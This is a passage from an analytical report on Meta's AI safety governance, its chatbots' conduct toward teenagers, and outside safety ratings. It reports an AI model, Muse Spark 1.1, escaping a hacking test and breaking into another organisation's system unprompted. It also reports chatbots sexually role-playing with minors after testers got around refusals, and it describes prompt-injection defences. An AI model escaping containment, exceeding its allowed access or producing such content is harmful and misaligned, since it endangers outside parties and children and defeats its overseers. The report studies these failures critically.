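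The audit and privacy committee also lost experience when Hock Tan and Tracey Travis retired from the board at the end of their terms in May 2026. Two of its three members, Peggy Alford and John Arnold, joined recently. The third, Nancy Killefer, is the chair. Tan's departure did remove one conflict of interest, because he runs Broadcom, which does business with Meta.

Roy Austin, Meta's former vice president of civil rights, has noticed the wider change. In *When an AI Manifesto Runs Into Reality* (2026), he asks which Zuckerberg wrote the August essay on AI and recalls one who had invested in teams devoted to responsible technology.

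### The board's new role

In that essay, Zuckerberg wrote that neither he nor anyone else should be the "sole decision-maker" on how superintelligence is deployed. He announced that Meta was giving its independent board the power to approve the safety criteria for model releases and review whether each release meets them. He encouraged other developers to do the same.

This would improve on the April framework, in which the board only oversees general compliance. But the essay does not give a starting date, name a committee, or say whether the review comes before the release and whether a bad review would stop it. Meta does not appear to have published the criteria or a charter for the new role since. The criteria may be in the "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework", which Meta cited in October when it opened Muse Spark 1.2, but Meta has not said so. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian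 research organisation, recalled promises from Meta's Facebook years and asked whether the company would follow through this time.

Eleven of the twelve directors are independent under the rules of Nasdaq, the exchange that lists Meta's shares. Those rules don't require Meta to have an independent majority, so it deserves some credit for having one. But many of the eleven have ties to the company. Six hold senior posts at businesses that buy advertising from Meta, and Meta pays three of those businesses for services. In 2025 Meta bought WaveForms AI, in which director Marc Andreessen's investment firm had a stake. Directors Patrick Collison and Charles Songhurst had served in an unpaid group that Zuckerberg set up in 2024 to advise him on AI, NDTV reported. The board concluded that none of the business relationships interferes with the directors' judgment.

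If the full board delegates the work, the audit and privacy committee would be the obvious choice. Another candidate is the risk and strategy committee, which advises on balancing growth against risk. Meta's *Charter of the Risk & Strategy Committee* (2025) does not mention AI safety. It lets the board remove members at any time, whereas removing members of the audit and privacy committee requires another committee's recommendation. Songhurst chairs the risk and strategy committee, which was formed in June 2025 and met twice that year. Its members include Andreessen, who would be a surprising choice to decide when a model is too dangerous, because his 2023 *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* listed "existential risk" and "risk management" among the names of a campaign against technology.

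### Whether the board could overrule Zuckerberg

Meta's *Corporate Governance Guidelines* give the board the power to appoint the chief executive, who then selects the other officers. On paper, nothing obvious would stop directors from rejecting weak safety criteria.

But Zuckerberg decides who the directors are. PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, which presents a shareholder proposal, puts his share of the votes above 61%. He has so many because his Class B shares carry ten votes each, while the Class A shares that the public buys carry one. Someone who owned 13.6% of a company, all in ten-vote shares, while everyone else held one-vote shares, would have

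$$\frac{10\times 13.6}{10\times 13.6+86.4}\approx 61\%$$

of the votes. That is roughly Zuckerberg's position. All directors stand for election every year, so one who blocked a model in the autumn would need his votes the following spring.

Other shareholders cannot outvote Zuckerberg even if they all agree, because he controls 61% of the votes. ICCR's *Meta SEC Filing* (2026) reports that, by its supporters' count, a 2025 proposal about hate on Meta's platforms won over 46% of the votes that Zuckerberg did not cast. That is about 18% of the total if everyone voted and he opposed it. In May 2026 the board opposed proposals for equal voting rights and for a report on how Meta oversees its use of data in AI. Barchart's *Meta Platforms Investors Reject Proposals as Zuckerberg Bets Big on AI* (2026) reports that shareholders rejected the outside proposals at that month's meeting.

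In practice, the directors can therefore only delay a release, argue and resign in public. This gives them some influence, since a resignation over safety would be very embarrassing for Meta. They would have more if Meta had promised to publish the board's reviews.

OpenAI made a clearer promise in September 2024. Its safety committee, together with the full board, can delay a launch until the company has addressed safety concerns, according to thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Openai independent safety board stop model releases*, a copy of a Verge story. The committee's members are also directors, so it is not fully independent either. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had left the committee by then, and he doesn't hold a majority of votes that would let him replace the board. Still, formal power can achieve little, as OpenAI's board found when it dismissed Altman in November 2023. He was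 back within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. Meta's directors would face the same pressure from staff and investors, as well as a controlling shareholder.

Announcing the plan required little of Meta. The announcement should get a likelihood ratio of about 1.1, in the invented example's terms, until Meta publishes the criteria and says what happens when a model fails them. B.T.'s *Zuckerberg om AI-sikkerhed* (2026) reports a related promise from late September. After a lunch with President Trump, Zuckerberg said that the leaders of several large technology companies had agreed to internal risk assessments, outside audits and a review of the auditors' reports by each company's leadership. Outside audits would address a weakness that Meta's own plan does not, but this promise is also only an announcement.

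### How the structure works in practice

Meta's organisation chart doesn't show whether the people who could stop an AI release would do so. Facebook's researchers found the harm to teenagers, but the managers above them failed to act on it. The same could happen with AI, because Zuckerberg can overrule everyone on the chart, so his own views matter a great deal.

Some of those views fit badly with the framework. Zuckerberg wrote in August that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have seldom caused a significant problem, and that Meta should adjust its strategy if "harmful examples" begin to emerge. He asked for humility about the risk and wanted developers to keep reducing it. But the framework exists to prevent irreversible catastrophes, and waiting for examples is the wrong policy for those. He also argued that government policies delaying American models by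 even a month could endanger the country's lead.

He acted more cautiously a few weeks later. In September he said that Meta had delayed the rollout of the Muse assistant for additional checks, according to Kanchwala in *Trust & Alignment Are Quickly Becoming The Most Important Capabilities*. A delay costs money, so it is better evidence of care than a new committee, and no one could have predicted it from the chart. But Zuckerberg also pointed to the liability that companies face if their AI causes harm, which would worry a careless company too. So would the risk that an assistant with access to people's email and bank accounts could fail very publicly.

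However, on August 5, 2026, Meta disclosed that Muse Spark 1.1 had reached the public internet during a test of its hacking ability and had broken into another organisation's system without anyone directing it to. Two days later Blunt Rochester (2026), a US senator from Delaware, wrote to Zuckerberg questioning Meta's containment, its monitoring and its process for authorising tests with reduced safeguards. Such tests are worth running, but only if the model cannot get out. Meta's disclosure of the failure counts in its favour. The framework makes the Chief AI Officer responsible for the entire evaluation process, so the same person answers for the escape and approves the next release.

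## How Meta's chatbots have treated teenagers

Meta's AI and social media businesses overlap in Meta AI, the chatbot that Meta put inside Instagram, WhatsApp and Facebook for anyone aged 13 or over. Until January 2026, teenagers could also talk to at least some of its characters, which are chatbots with a name, a face and a personality. The characters appeared in teenagers' messages next to their real friends. These products shared Instagram's problems with minors, which suggests that Meta's AI work is not cleanly separate from its platforms.

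### The chatbot rules

In August 2025 Reuters revealed "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal Meta rulebook of more than 200 pages. Staff and contractors used it to decide what Meta's chatbots could acceptably produce, according to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. The rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". They also allowed it to praise a child's attractiveness, and one approved example addressed a shirtless eight-year-old.

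Meta's policy did bar chatbots from describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable and, according to *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*, from describing sexual actions to a child during role-play. These limits make the policy hard to explain as an oversight, because someone had considered what it should prohibit.

Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had all approved the rules, so the mistake got past several layers of review.

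Meta confirmed the document was genuine. After Reuters asked about it, the company removed the passages that permitted flirting and romantic role-play with children. Its spokesman Andy Stone called those passages "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and acknowledged Meta had enforced its policies inconsistently. Stone said Meta had not revised other passages Reuters had raised, and the company declined to share the updated rules. Meta publishes its example limits for biological weapons, but its 2025 rules on children became public only because Reuters obtained them.

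### What the testers found

For The Wall Street Journal's *Meta’s ‘Digital Companions’ Will Talk Sex With Users* (2025), reporters held hundreds of test conversations with Meta's chatbots over several months. In January 2025, Meta AI engaged in sexual role-play with accounts registered to 13-year-olds, even when the user began by stating their age. It often refused at first, but the reporters could regularly get past the refusals by asking it to return to the previous scene.

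Meta called the tests "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical". It also said that sexual content made up 0.02% of its AI's responses to users under 18 over 30 days, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s AI companions will cross the line with teens, researchers find*. The company has a point, since a few hundred deliberate attempts show that a failure is possible but not how common it is. But 0.02% of responses can still affect many children. If a million teenagers each received 100 responses in a month, 20,000 responses would be sexual. If each affected teenager received ten of these, 2,000 teenagers would be affected. The figure is also Meta's own count, with the same weakness as its reports on harmful content. The problem was also known inside Meta, where one employee had written that testers could get inappropriate content within a few prompts, even after telling the chatbot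 they were 13.

Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media and technology for families, looked at a wider range of harms. Its testers used accounts that listed teenage ages and raised subjects such as self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. In August 2025 the group recommended that nobody under 18 use Meta AI (Common Sense Media, 2025). Robbie Torney, who runs its AI programmes, told a Senate subcommittee that only about one in five conversations with clear self-harm or suicide content had triggered an appropriate crisis response (*Written Testimony of Robbie Torney*, 2025). He did not give the number of conversations, so the margin of error is unknown. He said that the Washington Post had reviewed the tests and that many of the results had been independently corroborated.

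The chatbot's memory made things worse. Common Sense Media's *Meta AI* describes a tester who posed as a girl with an eating disorder. Meta AI stored her falling weight and her goals and kept bringing them up, but it did not store that she loved her sister or liked history lessons. The same assessment found that Meta AI filtered sexual content for teenagers much better than before, though not reliably, so Meta's fixes after the Journal's investigation had partly worked.

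### Warnings from inside Meta

The chatbots had been more cautious at first. At the hacker conference Defcon in 2023, contestants tried to make several companies' chatbots misbehave. Meta's misbehaved far less often than its rivals', but it was also duller. According to the Journal's sources, product managers then told staff that Zuckerberg was upset with the team for being too cautious. Meta later exempted romantic role-play from its ban on explicit content. A spokesman denied that Zuckerberg had resisted adding safeguards.

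Internal Meta messages that New Mexico obtained for its lawsuit over Facebook and Instagram became public in January 2026. *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors*, a Reuters story carried by LexisNexis, quotes several. In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, objected to offering adults romantic chatbots that posed as minors, and Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed. In March an employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls", but that leaders of the GenAI product group had refused, citing a decision by Zuckerberg. Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, also thought the approach to sexualised companions was unwise.

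Stone accused the state of cherry-picking. He pointed to messages reporting that Zuckerberg wanted to block explicit conversations for younger teenagers and stop adults from having romances with underage characters. The filing contained nothing Zuckerberg wrote himself, so both sides rely on other people's accounts of his views.

Even if Zuckerberg gave those instructions in February 2024, as Meta says, his company had not carried them out a year later. In early 2025, the Journal's reporters found that Meta AI was role-playing sex with 13-year-olds and that adults could still use a character called "Submissive Schoolgirl". Meta's rules for dangerous models also depend on staff carrying out senior officers' decisions.

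The messages also weaken the claim that separate people do Meta's AI safety work. Llama Guard's researchers belonged to GenAI too, and within four months of Llama Guard's release, other staff were complaining that GenAI's leaders had rejected parental controls. The researchers may have had no say in that decision.

### What a filter could have done

Suppose Meta had used Llama Guard to screen the chatbots' replies, with the 2025 rules as the policy in its prompt. A reply that flirts with a 13-year-old without describing a sexual act breaks none of those rules, so even a perfect classifier would label it "safe" and let it through.

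Meta could have fixed this by adding a filter category for romantic language addressed to anyone under 18. The filter would also have needed the user's age, because the same words might be acceptable between adults. Both changes are easy, but Meta would first have had to decide to forbid the content, and it had not done so.

Self-harm is different, because even the first Llama Guard had a category for it. If Llama Guard 4 had caught teenagers' messages about self-harm at its overall English rate of 69%, and each flag had brought up a helpline, teenagers would have received help more than three times as often as Torney reported. The comparison is rough because the 69% is an average over many kinds of content and many teenagers only hint at what is wrong. It is not publicly clear whether Meta AI was using Llama Guard at the time, but Meta's own product was still failing at a problem for which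 Meta had published a tool.

### Official pressure and Meta's changes

Senator Edward Markey wrote to Zuckerberg in September 2023 to warn him about the chatbots, and wrote again after the Reuters story. State attorneys general complained in a May 2025 letter, which the South Carolina Attorney General (2025) published. That September the Federal Trade Commission ordered Meta, OpenAI and five other companies to explain how they protect children who use their chatbots. The commission asked for internal research and the results of product experiments, according to PPC Land's *FTC orders seven AI chatbot companies to detail child safety measures*. The inquiry is a study rather than an enforcement action, and the commission does not appear to have published its findings. When the commission issued the order, Texas was already investigating Meta, and Brazil had demanded that the company remove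 sexual chatbots with childlike personas. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Agents Child Safety Sparks Laws and Lawsuits* that New York and California passed child safety laws for AI in October 2026.

Meta has changed its products for teenagers at least six times.

| When | What preceded the change | What Meta did |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | Staff lobbied senior executives | Barred registered teenagers from characters that users had made |
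| April 2025 | The Journal shared its findings | Gave teenagers a version of Meta AI that would not go beyond kissing |
| August 2025 | Reuters asked about the rules, and a senator opened an inquiry | Removed the passages and restricted teenagers' chats about self-harm and romance |
| January 2026 | New Mexico's trial was weeks away | Removed teenagers' access to all characters until it had built a new version |
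| July 2026 | Meta had lost in New Mexico and Los Angeles, and the states' trial was near | Began alerting parents to signs of suicide risk or self-harm |
| October 2026 | Meta had settled with the states | Extended parental supervision to the Meta AI app worldwide |

The first change counts in Meta's favour because its own staff brought it about before any newspaper had published tests. The later changes all followed bad publicity or legal pressure, but they still have some value. Removing the characters was a substantial step for a company whose chief executive considered them the future of social media.

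An AI system looks for worrying conversations, and a person checks each one before Meta alerts the parents. Najib and Dunn (2026), in *Meta says it will alert parents*, report that Meta consulted parents and mental health experts on what should trigger an alert. Meta is also working on a way to contact emergency services if someone seems to be in immediate danger. But only parents who use Instagram's supervision tools receive the alerts, and teenagers whose parents are less attentive may need the help more.

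### Whether the changes worked

On September 12, 2025, about two weeks after Meta announced its new restrictions, Common Sense researchers could still get harmful answers about eating disorders from Meta AI. Torney gave examples rather than a failure rate, so these results cannot show how much Meta AI's answers had improved.

In a larger study that followed in November, Common Sense Media (2025) worked with Stanford's Brainstorm Lab to test ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI. The chatbots had become better at handling explicit mentions of suicide and self-harm, but all four still regularly failed to recognise other mental health conditions. According to the full report, they answered single questions well but did much worse in long conversations, where they missed hints and lost track of earlier warning signs. Teenagers tend to have long conversations, so a company that tests its chatbot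 only on single questions will overestimate its safety.

No independent test of Meta AI with teenage accounts seems to have appeared since. Meta has moved the chatbot to its Muse models, removed the characters for teenagers and introduced the alerts. The group's "unacceptable" rating therefore applies to a product that has changed a great deal, and nobody outside Meta can say with much confidence how safe it is now.

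Meta can probably tell whether its changes worked. The Decoder's *Meta secretly tested ChatGPT, Gemini, and Character.AI* reports that hundreds of Meta's contractors posed as minors to test rival chatbots, in a project that ran until at least April 2026. They sent more than 45,000 prompts in a single round in August 2025, the month Reuters published Meta's own rules. *Meta Tested ChatGPT, Gemini on High-Risk Teen Prompts* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Meta described the work as safety benchmarking, which is a reasonable purpose. But if Meta also ran the prompts on its own chatbot, it has far better evidence than any outsider about whether its changes worked, and it does not appear to have published any.

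### Similar failures at OpenAI

OpenAI lacks Meta's history of running social networks, yet ChatGPT has failed teenagers in some of the same ways. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, killed himself in April 2025 after discussing suicide with ChatGPT. His parents allege in a lawsuit that it coached him, although it had also given him links to expert help. In October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) note in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that many of the accusations echo those that Meta had recently settled. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports the states' argument that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable and engaging to win users' trust and then abused that trust. OpenAI responded that its protections for young people lead the industry.

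OpenAI had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers that August, and Common Sense's new testing arm, the Youth AI Safety Institute, compared ChatGPT before and after the launch. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* covers more than 4,000 prompts. ChatGPT still refused explicit sexual role-play, but it failed to refer teenagers to crisis support in more than a quarter of the cases where it should have. Testers also discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts, and OpenAI sent no alerts to parents. If alerts worked on even a quarter of such accounts, the chance of getting none from 13 accounts would be only about 2%. The same test would be easy to run on Meta's alerts, and until someone does, Meta deserves little credit for announcing them.

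The Youth AI Safety Institute rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable" risk, the same rating Common Sense had given Meta AI. It has also rated xAI's Grok and Google's AI search features "unacceptable", while Anthropic's Claude, which is for adults only, received "moderate". Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026) reports OpenAI's objection that the tests did not reflect how its safeguards work. The institute takes money from some of the companies whose products it tests, though it says they have no influence over its findings.

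Missing the signs of a crisis thus seems to be an industry-wide weakness, and part of the cause is technical. It is weak evidence about Meta in particular, even if ChatGPT's record on crisis referrals in 2026 looks better than Meta AI's did a year earlier. Meta's written permission for romantic conversations with children is better evidence about the company. No comparable document from OpenAI is publicly known, and the Journal found that Meta was unique among its leading competitors in including romantic role-play in its characters' range of social interactions.

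### The safeguards in the Muse agent

Meta took much more care over security when it launched Muse, its personal agent, in September 2026. The agent can read a user's email, run programs and act while the user is away. Sheasha explains that Meta designed the system on the assumption that someone may have hijacked the agent:

1. Each user gets a separate virtual computer in Meta's cloud.
2. The agent works in a sealed-off part of that computer, where it has no access to the user's real passwords.
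3. Everything it sends to or receives from the outside world goes through a gatekeeper called Sentinel, which it cannot override.
4. Separate models check what goes into and comes out of the main model for dangerous requests and prompt injections.

Suppose an email contains a hidden instruction to send the user's bank password to a stranger. The main model might follow it, but the agent has no password to send, and Sentinel might also stop the message. This design is much stronger than relying on the model to detect every malicious instruction.

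Meta also pays outsiders to look for faults. It hardened Muse against problems that security researchers had found in a private programme, then opened the programme to everyone at launch, with rewards of up to $300,000. A successful prompt injection that affects a single user can earn up to $130,000. These are serious incentives, but there seems to be no independent study of how well the safeguards work. Meta also decides which results from the bounty programme become public.

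These safeguards mostly protect users from attackers and would do much less for a teenager who becomes dependent on the agent. Mills reports that critics have questioned whether the "cuddly" look of Meta's and OpenAI's agents appeals to children. Memory is another concern. Pogorelec says that Meta's Muse Wonder models, which it built for agents, carry details from one conversation to the next and retrieve them when they seem relevant. The old Meta AI did something similar with a tester's target weight, and there is no public test of whether the new models would handle such details better.

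### How far the failure carries over

Critics can find nearly every element of the Instagram story in the chatbots. Staff warned of harm to minors, leaders wanted a more engaging product, and Meta meanwhile reassured parents. Its guide for parents described the AI tools as "available to everyone" and did not mention romantic role-play. An advocate quoted by Common Dreams called the rules "not an oversight" but a system that normalised inappropriate interactions with minors. The chatbots are worse than the platforms in one respect, because Meta's own product wrote the harmful content, whereas other people wrote most of it on Instagram. Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor, told Reuters that there is a moral difference between letting a user post troubling material and producing it oneself.

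Meta's defenders can answer that this was a failure of product policy. The people who now test whether Muse helps with biological weapons did not write the rules on romance, and Meta has since broken up GenAI. Meta also has no financial motive to help someone make a pathogen, whereas flirting may keep a teenager in the app. Meta AI refuses dangerous biology requests, which shows that the company can make a chatbot refuse when it wants to.

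The defenders are right about the motives but less right about the people. Zuckerberg still chooses who approves releases, and the reported pattern, in which safety staff object and product leaders overrule them in his name, could recur with any risk. Nobody at the top has much reason to overrule a refusal to explain how to grow a virus, because it loses Meta almost no customers. But a long delay to a flagship model, or a filter that annoys paying customers, would put the same people under much the same pressure as the characters did.

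The episode deserves more weight than any single item in Meta's favour. Suppose 5% of careful companies, 25% of careless ones and 15% of selectively careful ones would have approved such rules and kept them until a journalist asked about them. The figure is lower for selectively careful companies than for careless ones because officials were already watching how Meta treated children. Starting from the invented probabilities used earlier for the three hypotheses, the chance that Meta's AI practice is separate and careful falls from 10% to about 3%. The chance that it is careless rises from 40% to 56%, and the chance that it is selectively careful falls from 50% to 42%. These figures cover Meta's AI as a whole, and the shift should be much smaller for biological and cyber risks alone, where the temptation that led Meta to loosen its chatbots is mostly absent.

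## How outside assessors rate Meta's AI safety

Outside assessors give Meta low marks for AI safety, though few of its competitors do much better. Most published scores predate the April 2026 framework and the first preparedness report. The main exception is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology.

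### The AI Safety Index

Seven specialists in AI and its governance graded nine companies for the index. The institute's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators up to June 3, 2026, mostly from public documents but also from a survey that Meta and four other companies answered. The specialists graded the domains they knew best and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades within each of the six domains, then averaged the six results. It used the US university scale, on which an A is worth 4 points and a D is worth 1.

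Meta scored 1.32, behind Anthropic (2.66), OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01). The table compares this with Meta's results in the institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025*, its *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* and the first edition, whose grades appear in Tom's Guide's *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard*. Only the last column reflects the new documents.

| | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
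|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | F (0.65) | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Rank | 6th of 6 | 5th of 7 | 6th of 8 | 4th of 9 |
| Risk assessment | D+ | D | D | D+ |
| Current harms | D | D+ | D+ | D- |
| Safety frameworks | F | D+ | D+ | C- |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | D- | D- | D | D+ |
| Information sharing | F | D | D- | D+ |

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted Meta's climb from sixth to fourth. The climb means little, because Meta would have come fourth even with its old score of 1.10. The two companies just ahead of it in December, xAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, had both dropped below that score.

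The 0.22 rise in Meta's overall score is more informative, because one generous reviewer could hardly have caused it. If five people graded each domain, one of them raising Meta's grade by a full letter in one domain would add only about 0.03 to the overall score.

Meta's grade for safety frameworks closely follows what it published. It got an F when it had no framework, a D+ after the first version and a C- after the rewrite. In the six months to July, the reviewers raised Anthropic's framework grade, left OpenAI's unchanged and lowered those of Google DeepMind and xAI, so Meta's improvement doesn't just reflect more lenient grading. They objected that Meta had retreated from its promise to pause, but evidently thought the additions outweighed this, which agrees with the comparison of the two texts above.

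The reviewers praised the framework's "strong threat modeling" but criticised the absence of any audit or stated board power over releases. They also considered the framework inadequate on chemical and biological weapons. The institute had given them an evidence sheet saying that Meta had disclosed no specific performance thresholds or benchmarks in that area. This is fair about the model's knowledge, but the sheet omits the example limits of 80% and 40% for refusing dangerous biology requests, so a reviewer who relied on it may have been slightly too harsh.

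On risk assessment, the panel credited Meta with running more tests and using more outside testers, but noted that it had not tested whether Muse Spark could manipulate people. None of the nine companies had reported an uplift study on the model under review. Meta had run one on Llama 3 405B in 2024, so it seems to have dropped a useful practice.

Every company outside the top three got an F for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Fortune (2025) that reviewers of the previous edition had found the absence of such plans "kind of jarring".

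### How the platform record affects the grade

The current harms domain covers the damage a company's AI products do. The evidence sheet for Meta describes its romantic chatbots and the $375 million verdict in New Mexico. One reviewer called Meta "notorious for kids' safety issues" and cited the verdict. But that trial was about Facebook and Instagram, and Meta had asked the judge to exclude any mention of AI chatbots. The D- is therefore partly based on Meta's platform record, so it isn't fully independent evidence that this record predicts how Meta handles AI.

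The verdict probably carried more weight because reviewers had little other evidence. Reviewers normally use four collections of outside safety benchmarks for this domain, but none had a score for Muse Spark, which Meta had not yet made generally available to developers. The institute had also just added incidents and military use as indicators, so some of Meta's fall from D+ to D- may come from changes in the index.

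The reviewers also lowered Meta's governance grade for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. They probably meant the case of Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook policy director. In 2025 Meta persuaded an arbitrator to order her to stop promoting her memoir about the company. How Meta treats critics is relevant to whether its AI staff would feel safe speaking up, but this evidence again comes from the social media business.

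The published grades make it possible to estimate how much this matters. If *S* is the overall score and *h* the score for current harms, the average of the other five domains is

$$\frac{6S-h}{5}$$

Meta's D- means that *h* is between 0.7 and 1.0. With *S* at 1.32, the other domains average between 1.38 and 1.44, so Meta would still have a D+ and rank fourth. Leaving out governance as well gives an average between 1.3 and 1.5, with the same grade and rank. The platform record lowers Meta's score, but it does not explain why Meta trails the leaders.

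Meta's improvement is also larger when the current harms domain is left out, with its average rising by 0.3 to 0.5 from December to July. However, reviewers knew which company they were grading, so their opinion of Instagram may also have influenced their scores in the other domains, and the calculation can't correct for that.

### Assessments of the written framework

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, avoids most of this problem because it grades only what a company's framework contains. A company gets 0% on a criterion that its framework does not mention and 100% for exemplary measures (Semafor, *AI risk management practices are severely lacking*, 2025). TIME reported in July 2025 that Meta scored 22%, behind Anthropic (35%) and OpenAI (33%) but ahead of Google DeepMind (20%) and xAI (18%). In October 2024, before Meta had a framework, SaferAI rated its risk management "very weak".

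Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria in four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. They calculated that a company could reach 52% by copying the best existing practice on every criterion. Meta's 22% was therefore respectable beside its rivals' scores but poor by the standards of risk management in other dangerous industries, from which SaferAI adapted its criteria.

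Those scores all concern the 2025 framework. The Future of Life Institute says SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, but no news outlet seems to have reported Meta's new result. The rewritten framework probably raised Meta's marks for governance, because it names responsible officers, and for measurable thresholds, because it includes example limits. It probably lowered Meta's marks for the commitment to pause, which had been Meta's best feature. The institute's reviewers used SaferAI's indicators, and their C- suggests that the changes helped overall.

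Zach Stein-Perlman, who created AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks companies' safety practices, reviewed the first framework on the forum LessWrong. He found the cyber thresholds very high and the commitments general. Both criticisms were reasonable. The corporate network scenario, for example, required full automation, but a model that did half the work for a human hacker could already cause great damage. Under the 2026 test of substantial contribution, such a model might count as high-risk. The example limits also make some of the commitments more specific.

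Fewer experts seem to have examined the new version. Stein-Perlman last updated his tracking sites in September 2025. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, included the first framework in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which describes what twelve such policies share but doesn't score them. Neither METR nor any government institute appears to have reviewed the new version. Apart from Zhu's count of the changes, the comments from the institute's panel may be the most detailed outside assessment of it.

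### Stanford's transparency index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by Stanford researchers, scores developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. Meta scored 31 for Llama 4 in December 2025, ninth of 13 companies, down from 60 for Llama 2 in May 2024. The researchers had changed many of the questions in between, and the average score also fell, from 58 to 41. But Meta lost 29 points while the average fell by 17, so the new questions probably explain only part of its decline.

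Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* gives the reasoning for each point. The first 27 questions cover the data, computing power and energy that went into the model, and Meta got credit for seven. It disclosed, for example, that it trained Llama 4 on public Instagram and Facebook posts and on people's conversations with Meta AI, but nothing about how it filtered the data or about the pay of the workers who produced training data.

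The scoring is sometimes pedantic. Meta reported that training took 7.38 million hours on graphics processors that draw up to 700 watts each. It got no point for energy use because it had not reported an amount of energy, but a reader can estimate it:

$$7.38\times10^{6}\ \text{hours}\times 700\ \text{watts}\approx 5{,}200\ \text{megawatt-hours}$$

Transparency is also only loosely related to safety. IBM came first with 95 points, but that does not mean it tests its models for dangerous abilities more thoroughly than other companies do. A company could document a dangerous model perfectly and then publish its weights.

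The Stanford researchers do not appear to have published a 2026 edition. If the next edition covers a Muse model, Meta should gain points because its preparedness reports describe risk tests and mitigations. The reports would help little on the questions about training data, where Meta lost many points in 2025.

### Open weights and free tools

Open weights can lower or raise a company's grade in the AI Safety Index. They count against a company on the indicator for whether users can remove a model's safeguards by retraining it, but in its favour on a privacy indicator, because people can run the model privately. The institute's sheets seem to contradict each other on Muse Spark, listing its weights as protected under the first indicator and as available under the second. The weights were closed when the institute stopped collecting evidence. Meta has since opened Muse Spark 1.2, so the company's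 position should worsen on the first indicator and improve on the second.

None of the 37 indicators measures whether a company gives away safety software. Reviewers could have counted Llama Guard or CyberSecEval as safety research or as help for outside researchers, but the institute mentions neither among Meta's strengths. It lists the framework's added detail and Meta's rewards for people who report flaws, which also cover catastrophic risks. The omission fits the view that the tools are weak evidence of care, but it also means Meta gets no credit for releasing them openly.

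### Documents and conduct

These assessors mostly judge what Meta publishes. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges it cannot verify companies' claims and must assume their official reports are true. Reviewers in its *AI Safety Index Report* (2025) had already pointed to a persistent gap between companies' published frameworks and their practice.

A company can raise some of its grades without making any model safer. One of the ten indicators for information sharing is whether a company answers the institute's survey, which Meta may have done for the first time in 2026. Another is whether it endorses an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe. The institute organised that call, so this indicator measures agreement with the institute's politics as well as openness.

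The institute's evidence also predates Muse Spark 1.1's escape from a test, the early release of Muse Spark Open's weights and the overdue report on Muse Wonder. It predates the July report too, in which Meta showed large improvements. The institute publishes the index twice a year, but a winter 2026 edition does not seem to have appeared yet.

The outside benchmarks are the part of the index that depends least on companies' own accounts. They lack scores for Muse Spark but allow a small check on Meta's testing. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, runs the MASK honesty test on many models. It found that GPT-5.5 lied in 9.9% of cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 53.8%, giving honesty scores of 90.1% and 46.2%. Meta's July report gave them 90.1% and 40.5%, so Meta seems to have tested GPT-5.5 fairly and Gemini perhaps a little harshly. This comparison does not directly test Muse Spark's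 own score.

Otherwise, the ratings add little to the evidence about Meta, because the reviewers graded the same framework, preparedness report and chatbot scandal that earlier sections have weighed. For someone who has counted those items, the ratings have a likelihood ratio very close to 1, since a careful company and a careless one with identical documents would get nearly identical grades. The comparison with rivals is still useful because it shows that three other companies under much the same commercial pressure have done noticeably better than Meta in most domains.

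Meta does not appear to have replied publicly to any of these ratings. A new Illinois law may eventually lead to better ones. It requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply with the law, including its requirement that they follow their own safety frameworks. An auditor with access to Meta's internal records could see whether Meta ran the tests it promised and who approved each release.
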